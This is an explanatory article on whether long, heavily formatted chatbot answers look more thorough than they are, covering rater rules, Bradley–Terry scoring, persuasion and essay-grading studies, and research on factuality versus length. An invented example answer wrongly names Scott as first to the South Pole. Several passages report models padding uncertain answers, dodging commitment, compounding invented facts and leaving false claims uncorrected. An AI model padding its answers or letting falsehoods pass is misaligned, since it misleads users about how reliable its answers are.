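# Long and Heavily Formatted AI Answers: Apparent Thoroughness and Actual Correctness

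## What it means for an answer to look more thorough than it is

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question in one line or in a page. Chatbots often give the longer answer, with headings, bulleted lists and bold type. Such an answer looks careful, and researchers have studied how much that appearance misleads people. This matters beyond what one reader believes, because companies also use people's judgements of answers to rank their models and train new ones. They increasingly use other language models as judges, and those can make the same mistake.

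Length and layout are surface features, meaning properties that anyone can measure without knowing whether the content is true. For example, a program with no medical knowledge can count the words in a medical answer. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that is not justified by their content, and format bias is a similarly unjustified preference for headings, lists, bold type or emojis. Preferring a longer or more formatted answer is sometimes justified, because extra length can add useful content and a list can be the best way to present information.

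### One question and three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, and in what year it got there. Here is a short answer, invented like the two that follow it:

> Roald Amundsen led it, and it reached the Pole in 1911.

A padded answer might run:

> The race to the South Pole is one of the most fascinating chapters in the history of exploration. Antarctica is the coldest, driest and windiest continent, and travel into its interior demanded planning, courage and endurance. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen led the first expedition to reach the Pole, arriving in 1911. His achievement remains a landmark, and it continues to inspire people today.

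And a formatted answer:

> **First to the South Pole**
>
> Robert Falcon Scott, a British naval officer, led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, in **1912**.
>
> **Key facts**
>
> - Expedition: *Terra Nova*, 1910–1913
> - Arrival: 17 January 1912
> - Party: five men
>
> **Scientific legacy**
>
> Scott's party collected rocks and fossils on the return march.

The short answer and the padded answer are correct. The formatted answer is wrong, though almost everything in it is true. Scott's party of five did arrive on 17 January 1912 and did collect fossils, but Amundsen had arrived about five weeks earlier. The false part is the word "first", which is what the person asked about. Correctness therefore has to mean that the claims answering the question are true, because a marker who counted true sentences would give the formatted answer a good grade.

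An answer is complete when it covers everything the question asked. "1911" alone would be correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the leader. The short answer covers both parts in eleven words, and the padded answer is no more complete. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which publishes the company's standing instructions for its Claude chatbots, makes the same point in the April 2026 text for Claude Opus 4.7: "a one-line answer that addresses every part of the question is complete."

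Clarity is how easily a reader can find and understand an answer's content, whether or not that content is correct. The formatted answer is wrong but fairly clear. A reader will see Scott and 1912 at a glance, and will need longer to find Amundsen in the padded paragraph.

Apparent thoroughness is the impression that an answer is complete and well founded, whether or not it is. The padded and formatted answers both give this impression more strongly than the short one. In the padded answer, the impression comes from padding, which is text that adds length without adding correct information the question calls for. What counts as padding depends on the question. If the person had asked why nobody reached the Pole sooner, the sentence about cold and wind would have been part of the answer.

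### Headings, lists and bold type

Language models produce plain text. The headings and bullets come from Markdown, a set of plain-text symbols that a chat window converts into layout. Gruber (2004) designed it for people writing web pages, with the aim that a document should stay readable even before conversion. Three pieces of the formatted answer look like this:

| As typed | As displayed |
|---|---|
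| `# First to the South Pole` | The words "First to the South Pole" as a heading, in large type |
| `**1912**` | **1912** |
| `- Party: five men` | • Party: five men |

The symbols are so regular that a short program can count them, and models differ a good deal in how they use them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) took answers from five chatbots of 2024 and replaced all the text with "xxx", keeping only the bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks. A classifier trained on what remained still identified the right chatbot 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. So a person who prefers one model's answers is usually preferring its layout as well, which makes it hard to separate the two preferences afterwards.

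Formatting also has legitimate uses. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series* recommends lists for steps in a process, for requirements, and for conditions and exceptions. For example, it cites a drilling-permit rule that puts five required pieces of information into one long sentence. If they were listed, an applicant could check them off one by one. The guide also says that tables help make complex relationships clear, as when a reader has to compare several products on price, weight and battery life. But it warns that writers can overuse lists and so give weight to trivial matters. The key facts in the formatted answer above fit that description, since the person asked only for a name and a year.

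Too little structure is also a problem. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives developers a sample instruction that reserves lists for "truly discrete items", but warns that the instruction can remove structure the content needs, because Claude Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models.

### Who judges the answers

The ordinary reader is in the weakest position, having usually asked because they did not know. Researchers who study readers often ask them how confident they are that an answer is right, and then work out their discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who is 80% confident in right answers and 50% confident in wrong ones discriminates fairly well. Someone who is 80% confident in both does not discriminate at all. (The term applies to a model's confidence in the same way.)

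Raters are people who score answers or choose between them for evaluation or training, usually for pay and under written rules. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published the rules for one such project, at the chip maker Nvidia, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers and marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid. They had to prioritise instruction following, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They also had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, penalise needless verbosity and prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

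A rater who followed these rules would pick the short answer over the padded one by a small margin, and over the formatted one by a large margin, provided they looked up the date. But good formatting also counts in its own right. Raters can choose "much better" when only one answer is correct, or when the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting, so a rater who prefers a well-laid-out answer may just be following the rules. Completeness also counts as part of correctness under the rules, so not every rater works with the distinctions drawn above. The raters also did not agree closely. Their raw choices scored 0.489 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

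Voters on comparison sites, often called arenas, have no such rules. On Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) points out that rankings built from such votes measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

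The remaining judges are programs. An automated judge is a language model prompted to score one or more answers to a question or to pick the best one. A reward model is more specialised. Developers train it on raters' choices to give any answer a numerical score, then use those scores to train another model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

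Most of these judgements are pairwise comparisons, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People find this easier than scoring each answer out of ten, and it picks up differences that scores can hide. In the Nvidia project, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred. Its weakness is that it depends on the opponents. A mediocre model that only meets bad ones will have a high win rate. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor a score, *s*, and making the chance that A beats B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

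$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If models A and B have equal scores, the chance that judges prefer A is one half, and it climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. If judges prefer A to B in 75 comparisons out of 100, the odds are 3 to 1, and the best-fitting scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If they also prefer B to model C in 60 out of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.41. The differences add up, so A leads C by about 1.5 and is predicted to win about 82% of comparisons with C, even if the two have never been compared. Arenas usually scale the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which would put A about 191 points ahead of B.

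Reward models rest on the same formula, with single answers in place of whole models. For each pair that a rater has judged, Wang and colleagues compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function from the previous formula. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score and falls to 0.29 if the chosen one leads by 1.10, so training widens the gap in favor of the answer the rater chose. Neither formula has a term for truth, so the scores will follow whatever quality raters favor, whether that is correctness or length.

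### When a surface feature misleads

To call length or layout misleading, a researcher has to show either that changing it changes the judgement while correctness stays the same, or that it causes the judge to prefer a worse answer.

The short answer and the padded answer suit the first kind of demonstration because they make the same claim. If readers of the padded answer are more confident that Amundsen got there first, its length has misled them. They happen to be right, but they have no better grounds for confidence than readers of the short one. A judge can reasonably choose the answer with headings as nicer to read, but is mistaken to choose it as more likely to be true if the two make identical claims.

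The question judges most often face, "Which is better?", falls awkwardly in between. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave automated judges 50 pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and treated "tie" as the only unbiased verdict. Because the Markdown version might really be easier to read, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. On average they chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five automated judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. Soumik concludes that this is bias and not a readability advantage. Two people and 30 pairs are weak evidence about human readers in general, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that those four judges overrate Markdown.

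Length is harder to isolate than layout, because added text nearly always adds claims. Soumik also used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A judge should call these pairs a tie only if the added text is pure padding. Another 25 pairs compared a full answer with a cut-off copy, and a good judge should choose the full one. Together, the two sets can distinguish a judge that favors length from one that favors completeness.

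The second kind of demonstration needs an answer that is known to be worse, like the formatted one. Suppose 45% of readers prefer it to the short answer. They are all mistaken, but the formatting may not be the reason, since some of them may have already believed that Scott was first. The researcher also has to show other readers the same wrong answer as plain text. If the researcher assigns readers to the two versions at random, and only 30% prefer the plain version to the short answer, then the formatting accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points.

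A correlation between length and votes does not show that longer answers look more thorough than they are. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, and better models may also write longer answers with more headings. On Compar:IA, models that format more tend to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that presentation may sway voters regardless of content, or that stronger models may produce clearer structure as part of a better answer. Adding style features to the Bradley–Terry model changes the ranking but does not settle which explanation is right. They write that settling it requires an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

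## Why people read length and layout as signs of quality

Psychologists studied how readers respond to long messages decades before chatbots existed. Their main theory is that readers judge a message by its content when they are willing and able to, and otherwise judge it by features that are easier to assess, such as the number of arguments.

### Length as a substitute for checking

The best-known version of the theory is in Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about a message's arguments, which requires motivation (caring about the topic) and ability (knowing enough about it and being free of distractions). If either is lacking, the reader relies more on peripheral cues, which can change an opinion without any weighing of the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare this reader to a student who has not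 studied for a multiple-choice exam and picks answers by rules such as "a" being seldom right. The student may be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. In another of their examples, a cigarette advertisement lists twenty reasons to buy the brand, and a teenager who does not smoke might briefly think better of the brand just because there are so many reasons.

In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had undergraduates read an editorial promoting a campus policy, with three or nine arguments that were either all strong or all weak. The researchers also varied how much the students had at stake in the policy. Catapano (2023) summarises the results in *15 reasons you should read this article!*. Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with more at stake found nine strong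 arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones less persuasive, presumably because they noticed that the arguments were weak.

Nine arguments contain more substance than three, however, so this does not test length alone. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) came closer to doing so in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list their beliefs about preserving the environment, and two more to list what they had done about it. A week or two later, each student read an invented interview in which a biology student gave three reasons for not being strongly in favor of preservation. The reasons were strong or weak, and short or long. The long reasons averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 75, but both contained essentially the same information, and other students had rated them as similar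 in strength.

The table gives students' average opinions afterwards, adjusted for what they had thought before. The scale runs from 1 to 15, and a higher number means the interview persuaded them more.

| Amount students had listed | Strong reasons, long | Strong reasons, short | Weak reasons, long | Weak reasons, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little (under 4 items) | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
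| Moderate (4 to 6) | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| A lot (over 6) | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

The extra words moved the least informed students by about a point and a half, a statistically significant effect. They barely moved the best informed, who responded to the strength of the reasons instead. But the difference in length's effect across the three groups was not significant overall, so the experiment is better evidence that length can sway uninformed readers than that knowledge protects against it.

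It is also unclear why the longer reasons persuaded the least informed students. Students did not rate the long reasons as more valid than the short ones. They did rate the speaker as more expert when he gave the long version, but in the raw averages this difference appeared mostly among the best informed students, whose opinions hardly changed. So his apparent expertise does not easily explain the effect on the least informed.

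Other experiments have not found that people with little at stake respond to the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980) compared messages with two and six arguments, and the less involved readers responded to the speaker's likability rather than the number of arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared three arguments with nine and found no significant effect at either level of involvement. Students in the high-involvement group had voted on their own final exam questions, and the paper suggests that mentioning the exam may have made everyone read diligently.

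More arguments can also make readers suspicious. Catapano, working with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, showed people an Instagram post that gave three or nine reasons to like a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the person posting was more knowledgeable but also more biased. They rated the coffee slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In a second experiment, ten positive restaurant reviews by one person were no more persuasive than a single review. Readers may be less likely to discount a long answer from a chatbot, because it has no obvious stake in most of the questions it answers, but these experiments did not test that.

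All of this research measured opinions about policies and products, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Applying it to factual questions is an extrapolation, though researchers have since run experiments on readers of AI answers.

### Essay graders and word counts

Grading an essay is closer to judging an answer, and teachers ought to be hard to sway, since they know the subject and have to read the content. In the 1960s, Page tried to reproduce teachers' grades by computer (*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*). The computer could not measure qualities such as apt word choice, so Page looked for features it could count that tended to accompany them. He called these "proxes", short for approximations.

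At least four teachers judged each of 272 high school essays, and an essay-grading program measured 30 features of the text. The number of words had a correlation of 0.32 with the teachers' ratings. Average word length had a higher correlation, 0.51, but the number of words got the largest weight when the program combined all 30 features. The combined score had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. On new essays, the program agreed with individual teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with one another, even though it largely ignored word order. Layout was barely correlated with the ratings, at 0.06 for the number of paragraphs, 0.04 for having a title and 0.01 for underlining.

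The issue became a public controversy in 2005, when the SAT, an American college admissions test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at MIT, went through the graded samples the College Board had released. *SAT problems* (Hoy, 2005) quotes a New York Times article that lists 15 from a book for schools, 23 from a website and 16 used to train graders. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that the shortest essays, of about 100 words, got the lowest grade and the longest, of about 400, got the highest. Perelman said that anyone grading by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, he added that he could guess a sample's score from across a room. He also objected that the official guide told scorers to overlook some factual errors.

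In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw replied with a much larger sample of 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. They found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score. Word count accounted for 39% of the variation in scores, which is a lot for something that can be measured without reading the essay, but far less than Perelman's samples had suggested. Some of those samples were training material chosen to illustrate each grade, which probably made the pattern look stronger than it is. One essay of 220 words scored 11 out of 12. Kobrin and colleagues also point out that students need a certain length to develop a point of view, which was part of what the graders were marking.

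Kobrin and colleagues found that essays reaching the second page scored 7.4 on average, while the others scored 5.3. Word count explained most of that gap, but after the researchers adjusted for it, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. So among essays with the same number of words, those that ran onto the second page tended to score higher. Graders may have been responding to the look of a full page, but the students who reached the second page may also have written better essays in ways that nobody measured. The number of paragraphs added almost nothing to the prediction of scores once word count was included.

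Kobrin and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate the explanations. Researchers would write essays on the same topic with the same examples, varying only the length, and have graders score them as usual. Without such an experiment, the grades show only that length was correlated with whatever graders valued, not that it misled them.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied how people respond to explanations when added text contributes nothing to the logic. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation. The bad ones were mostly circular. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, and the bad explanation was that people make mistakes when judging what others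 know. Some readers saw a version that also said brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobes, which doesn't make the explanation any less circular.

Ordinary adults and students in a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and the difference was largest for bad explanations. Neuroscience experts were not misled, which fits the experiment by Wood and colleagues, where the students who knew the subject best were also the least affected by irrelevant material.

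Adding neuroscience to explanations made them longer as well as more satisfying, so length could have caused the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study of 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. Length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also replicated the original effect in 2015, and found that irrelevant neuroscience was more appealing than irrelevant social science, so the subject of the extra text matters too. Adding brain images to the text made no further difference, which suggests that not everything that looks scientific impresses readers.

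Satisfaction is not the same as belief, however. A reader can enjoy an explanation more without becoming more confident that it is true.

### When length is evidence, and when it stops being evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that people process cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. They reject the sharp division between the two in the theory described so far, which makes relying on length sound like laziness. A cue can be more or less relevant than an argument. On this view, how good length is as evidence depends on how often correct and incorrect answers are long.

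Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that 70% of the correct ones but only 40% of the incorrect ones are long. (These figures are invented.) The chance that a long answer is correct is then:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.20} \approx 64\%$$

A short answer is correct only a third of the time. A reader who trusts every long answer and distrusts every short one will judge 65 out of 100 answers correctly without checking any of them, compared with 50 by guessing.

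Whether that is good enough depends on how long checking takes. If a check takes ten minutes and always settles the matter, checking all 100 answers takes 1,000 minutes and corrects 35 verdicts, or nearly half an hour for each. Most people should spend that time when the answer is the dose of a medicine, though few would for a pub quiz.

Now suppose that whoever writes the answers starts padding the short ones, whether or not they are correct:

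| Share of short answers padded | Chance a long answer is correct | Chance a short answer is correct | Verdicts right when trusting length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 33% | 65% |
| Half | 55% | 33% | 57.5% |
| All | 50% | No short answers left | 50% |

Padding has not made any answer worse, and half are still correct, but readers have lost a way of telling which half. Readers who trust long answers as much as before will be 64% confident in answers that are right 50% of the time. Any remaining short answers are as likely to be incorrect as before, but there are fewer of them. If writers pad incorrect answers more than correct ones, length can even become a sign that an answer is incorrect. For example, if 70% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones are long, a long answer is correct only about 44% of the time.

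Length used to be a useful sign of quality because writing more took knowledge and skill. Someone who knows little about a topic soon runs out of things to write, and filling two pages by hand in 25 minutes takes some fluency. Length becomes a weaker sign when writing more gets easy or when writers learn that length is rewarded. Both can apply to a language model, since it can produce another paragraph in seconds and its developers may have trained it on the choices of raters who liked long answers.

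The SAT essay shows how quickly people respond when length is rewarded. Emily Rackleff, a student in Oregon, told Salon (2005) that she and others had heard about Perelman's finding on their way to the test: "So we all tried to write as much as possible." The test's time limit at least restricted how much they could write.

The same argument applies to headings and lists. A person usually has to sort material before putting it under headings, so a well-organised page is some evidence that the writer understands the subject. A model can produce the same look with only a few symbols. But there is little evidence that readers took layout as a sign of quality before chatbots. Paragraphs and underlining hardly mattered to the teachers in Page's study, and the students in the persuasion experiments were responding to words.

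### Where the argument could fail

The weakest assumption is that lengthening an answer has no effect on its correctness, because the extra text may contain a missing step, a needed exception or the working that leads to the right result. If writing at length raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, readers are better off, even if every answer is now long and length cannot signal which ones are wrong. A long answer can also give readers more to check, such as a date or a faulty calculation.

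The 70% and 40% are also assumptions, and the real gap could be smaller or reversed. Hard questions may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. If so, long answers would be wrong more often overall, even if the longer of two answers to the same question were usually better.

The calculation also assumes that readers judge answers only by length and never change their habits. Readers who know the subject can judge the content, as the best informed students did in the environment experiment, so they lose little when length stops being informative. Others may learn to discount length. In the third of Catapano's experiments, 84% of people expected a reviewer to leave only one review of a restaurant, and a second review made the reviewer seem more biased. But they were comparing the reviewer with what is normal on such sites. If nearly every chatbot answer is long, a reader who cannot check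 the content has no such reason to become suspicious of a long one.

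## Whether longer answers are more often correct

The padding calculation assumed that making an answer longer doesn't affect its correctness. Whether that is true depends on what the extra text is. A model can write out its working before answering, explain its answer afterward, or add factual claims that go beyond the answer.

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it, so working written before an answer can change the answer. A model multiplying 17 by 24 can write down 340 and 68, and then it only has to add them. But if it writes 350 by mistake, the total will be wrong too. An explanation written after the answer can't change it, unless the model finds a mistake and retracts the answer. The explanation can still give false reasons for a true answer, or make a false answer look well founded. Further claims help when an answer is incomplete,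 such as when a question asks who first reached the South Pole and in what year, and the answer names only Amundsen. Once the answer is complete, more claims can't make it more correct, and each one may be false.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before replying. This reasoning is usually separate from the reply, and readers do not always see it. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before a one-line answer, so studies of how long models reason are weak evidence about how long the visible answer should be.

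### The arithmetic of further claims

If each claim in an answer has the same chance *p* of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are true is:

$$P(\text{all true}) = p^n$$

| Claims in the answer | All true, if each is 95% reliable | All true, if each is 99% reliable | Average number false, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 0.25 |
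| 10 | 60% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 21% | 74% | 1.5 |

If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 30 claims is entirely correct only about a fifth of the time. A reader who needs just one of those claims, such as the name of an explorer, is no worse off than with a short answer, but someone who copies the whole answer into an encyclopedia article will usually copy at least one mistake.

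Claims in real answers are not independent, partly because a model is more reliable on some topics than others. Suppose it is always right about half of all topics and 90% reliable on the rest. Its average is still 95%, but 52% of its 30-claim answers will be entirely correct, because all the errors are in answers about the weaker topics. The formula also assumes that the thirtieth claim is as reliable as the first. If a model puts its most reliable claims first, long answers will be entirely correct less often than the table suggests.

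### Factual precision in longer answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker split each answer into single facts and looked for support on Wikipedia, then through Google. Factual precision, the share of facts with support, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words in the biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions.

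If the number of facts grows in proportion to the words, the longer biographies contain nearly five times as many true facts as the shorter ones, and more than eight times as many false ones. Which length is better depends on whether the reader cares more about coverage or avoiding errors. Some of the decline may come from the checker, which agreed with human annotators 89% of the time. Longer biographies probably include more obscure details, and the checker counts a true detail as an error if it can't find a source.

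Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it knows well. Length alone did not seem to cause it. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words about someone's career, precision stayed at about 92.5%, whether the preceding section on the person's early life was 100 or 400 words long. But 400 words on a single topic were less precise than 200 words on each of two. With early life and career as the topics, precision was 86.0% for the single-topic text and 88.3% for the two-topic text. A long answer that covers several topics may therefore be more reliable than an equally long one that gives more detail on a single topic.

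A small planted error did not make later sentences less precise either. The researchers changed a date in the first sentence of each biography, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from 1942 to 1943, and let the model continue. The remaining sentences were 91.2% precise, compared with 90.8% after the true opening.

Other experiments have found stronger links between claims. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested whether models give the same facts in short and long answers. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, then asked 16 small models the five questions separately and all at once. Nearly all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. For 73% to 78% of facts, a model was either right both times or wrong both times, and wrong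 both times was more common. So most failures came from facts the models had not learned, though the models also got some facts wrong in the long answer that they got right when asked separately.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth, possibly in part because later questions were harder. Accuracy also varied with the model's previous answers. It rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues think each success or error makes another more likely. But they chose half their topics from little-read Wikipedia pages, and a model that has answered four questions correctly is probably on a topic where it is more accurate in general. Under either explanation, the answers aren't independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities of being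 correct gives the wrong probability that all of them are.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) has more direct evidence that one part of an answer affects the rest. In its experiments, making the model's choice of words less risky early in a response reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 13 to 33 percentage points. The responses stayed the same length, and the number of claims did not change consistently. The reductions are upper bounds because they come from whichever version of the intervention worked best for each model.

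These results may be compatible with the planted-error test, since a slightly wrong birthday has little bearing on other facts about someone's life. An error matters more if later sentences depend on it. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues cite earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model makes a false claim and then justifies it with more false claims. Snowballing is a particular risk when a model gives an answer first and explains it afterward.

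### Working before the answer

Long reasoning is often a sign of a mistake. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). For both models and both problem sets, incorrect responses were longer on average than correct ones. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

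| Model and problems | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaler, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaler, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

Question difficulty could explain this. Su and colleagues found evidence that difficulty increases length. DeepScaler used an average of 1,691 tokens on MATH problems that both models always got right, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaler always got right. Since all these responses were correct, mistakes can't have caused the extra length.

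The researchers held difficulty constant by ranking ten responses to each question from the same model by length. The shortest responses were the most accurate in one of the four combinations, the second shortest in two, and the fourth shortest in the other. Accuracy then declined as responses got longer. So difficulty does not explain the whole pattern, and a moderately short response to a question tends to be more accurate than a very long one.

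This still does not prove that writing more causes mistakes. A mistake may instead make a response longer, because the model generates more text to correct it. The researchers also limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, so a response cut off before giving an answer would be both wrong and among the longest. Incorrect MATH responses averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off this way.

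Su and colleagues also trained the models to prefer the shorter of two responses, whether or not it was correct, and tested them with a higher limit. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60% without a significant loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from incorrect responses, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter, so at least some of their reasoning had been unnecessary.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 standard test problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. On those problems, instructions to be brief, such as a 50-word limit for mathematics, raised the accuracy of four large models from 40.2% to 66.5%. The accuracy of three small models fell by 3.1 percentage points.

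The choice of problems probably exaggerates the benefit. If a student retakes only the questions they got wrong, their score will tend to rise even if they have learned nothing. These 115 problems were chosen because large models did badly on them and small models did well, so after almost any change to the prompt, the large models would probably have improved and the small ones done slightly worse. A fairer test would apply the same instructions to all 1,485 problems. Hakim also found that accuracy fell in models of both sizes when they had to give only the final answer, and that brevity did not help the large models catch up on reading-comprehension questions, which may require combining several sentences.

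Reasoning can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions that assumed a claim was true, sometimes wrongly. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models' answers more decisive, including the wrong ones. When the models agreed with a false claim, their reasoning sometimes built one invented fact on another or left out facts that counted against the claim.

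### Writing more when uncertain

A language model may write more when it is unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation, and define it as giving a response that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, told the models to use a single phrase if possible, and counted any response over three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose responses 29% of the time on average, and Llama 3 70B, the most concise model, 14%.

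Some of these responses seem to avoid committing to an answer. One model described a dataset of 3,029 items as very large when asked for its size. Another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear; the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other verbose responses repeated the question or added unrequested detail or formatting symbols.

Zhang and colleagues scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. This should favor verbose responses, since extra words can only add matches, but concise ones scored 12 points higher on average. In some cases verbose responses did better. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's scored 9 points higher than its concise ones on one set of questions about long documents. In the four models tested for uncertainty, longer responses also had higher uncertainty, which the researchers estimated partly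 from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words.

The difficulty of the question could be the cause here too, in which case cutting the extra words would not make the answer right. Wordiness can still be a sign that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues sent questions to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose response, and got better results than by choosing questions at random for the same cost. But their experiment mostly distinguishes three-token answers from slightly longer ones, so it does not show that a page is less reliable than a paragraph.

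### When brevity lowers accuracy

Telling a model to be brief can remove a correction as well as any errors that extra text would add. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models on questions drawn from satirical articles and similar sources. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. There was no such plan, but one answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement.

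Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models some questions with neutral instructions and others with instructions to be concise. Asking for concise answers made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the models and lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant effect. The study left out reasoning models, which might behave differently.

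*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that a model needs space to point out a false premise, explain the error and give accurate information. That is plausible for a complicated myth, but some false premises can be corrected in a few words, such as "There is no such plan." A request for a brief answer may instead lead the model to give the kind of answer the question seems to call for, such as the name of a country.

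More recent models have a similar problem. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside ordinary work requests that specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone, but only 10% inside the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99% to 68%. The researchers tried up to ten requests for each claim, so a single request would probably fail less often than these figures suggest.

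Lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. In one smaller model that the researchers examined internally, the model gave the wording of the false claims about the same probability in both settings. Lack of space is not the obvious explanation either, since the requests discouraged comments in general, and some of the models' failure to comment came from following that instruction. Telling a model to leave out unrequested material in order to reduce padding can also exclude the one unrequested sentence the reader needed.

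### Markdown and task accuracy

Formatting can affect whether an answer is correct, because a model has to produce the symbols while it works on the problem. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to respond in Markdown, LaTeX (used to typeset mathematics), or JSON or XML (used to exchange data between programs). These requirements substantially lowered the performance of six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on reasoning and writing tasks. Most of the loss came from the instruction to use a format rather than from software that forced the output to comply. Most of the recent closed models, which run only on company servers, lost little or nothing.

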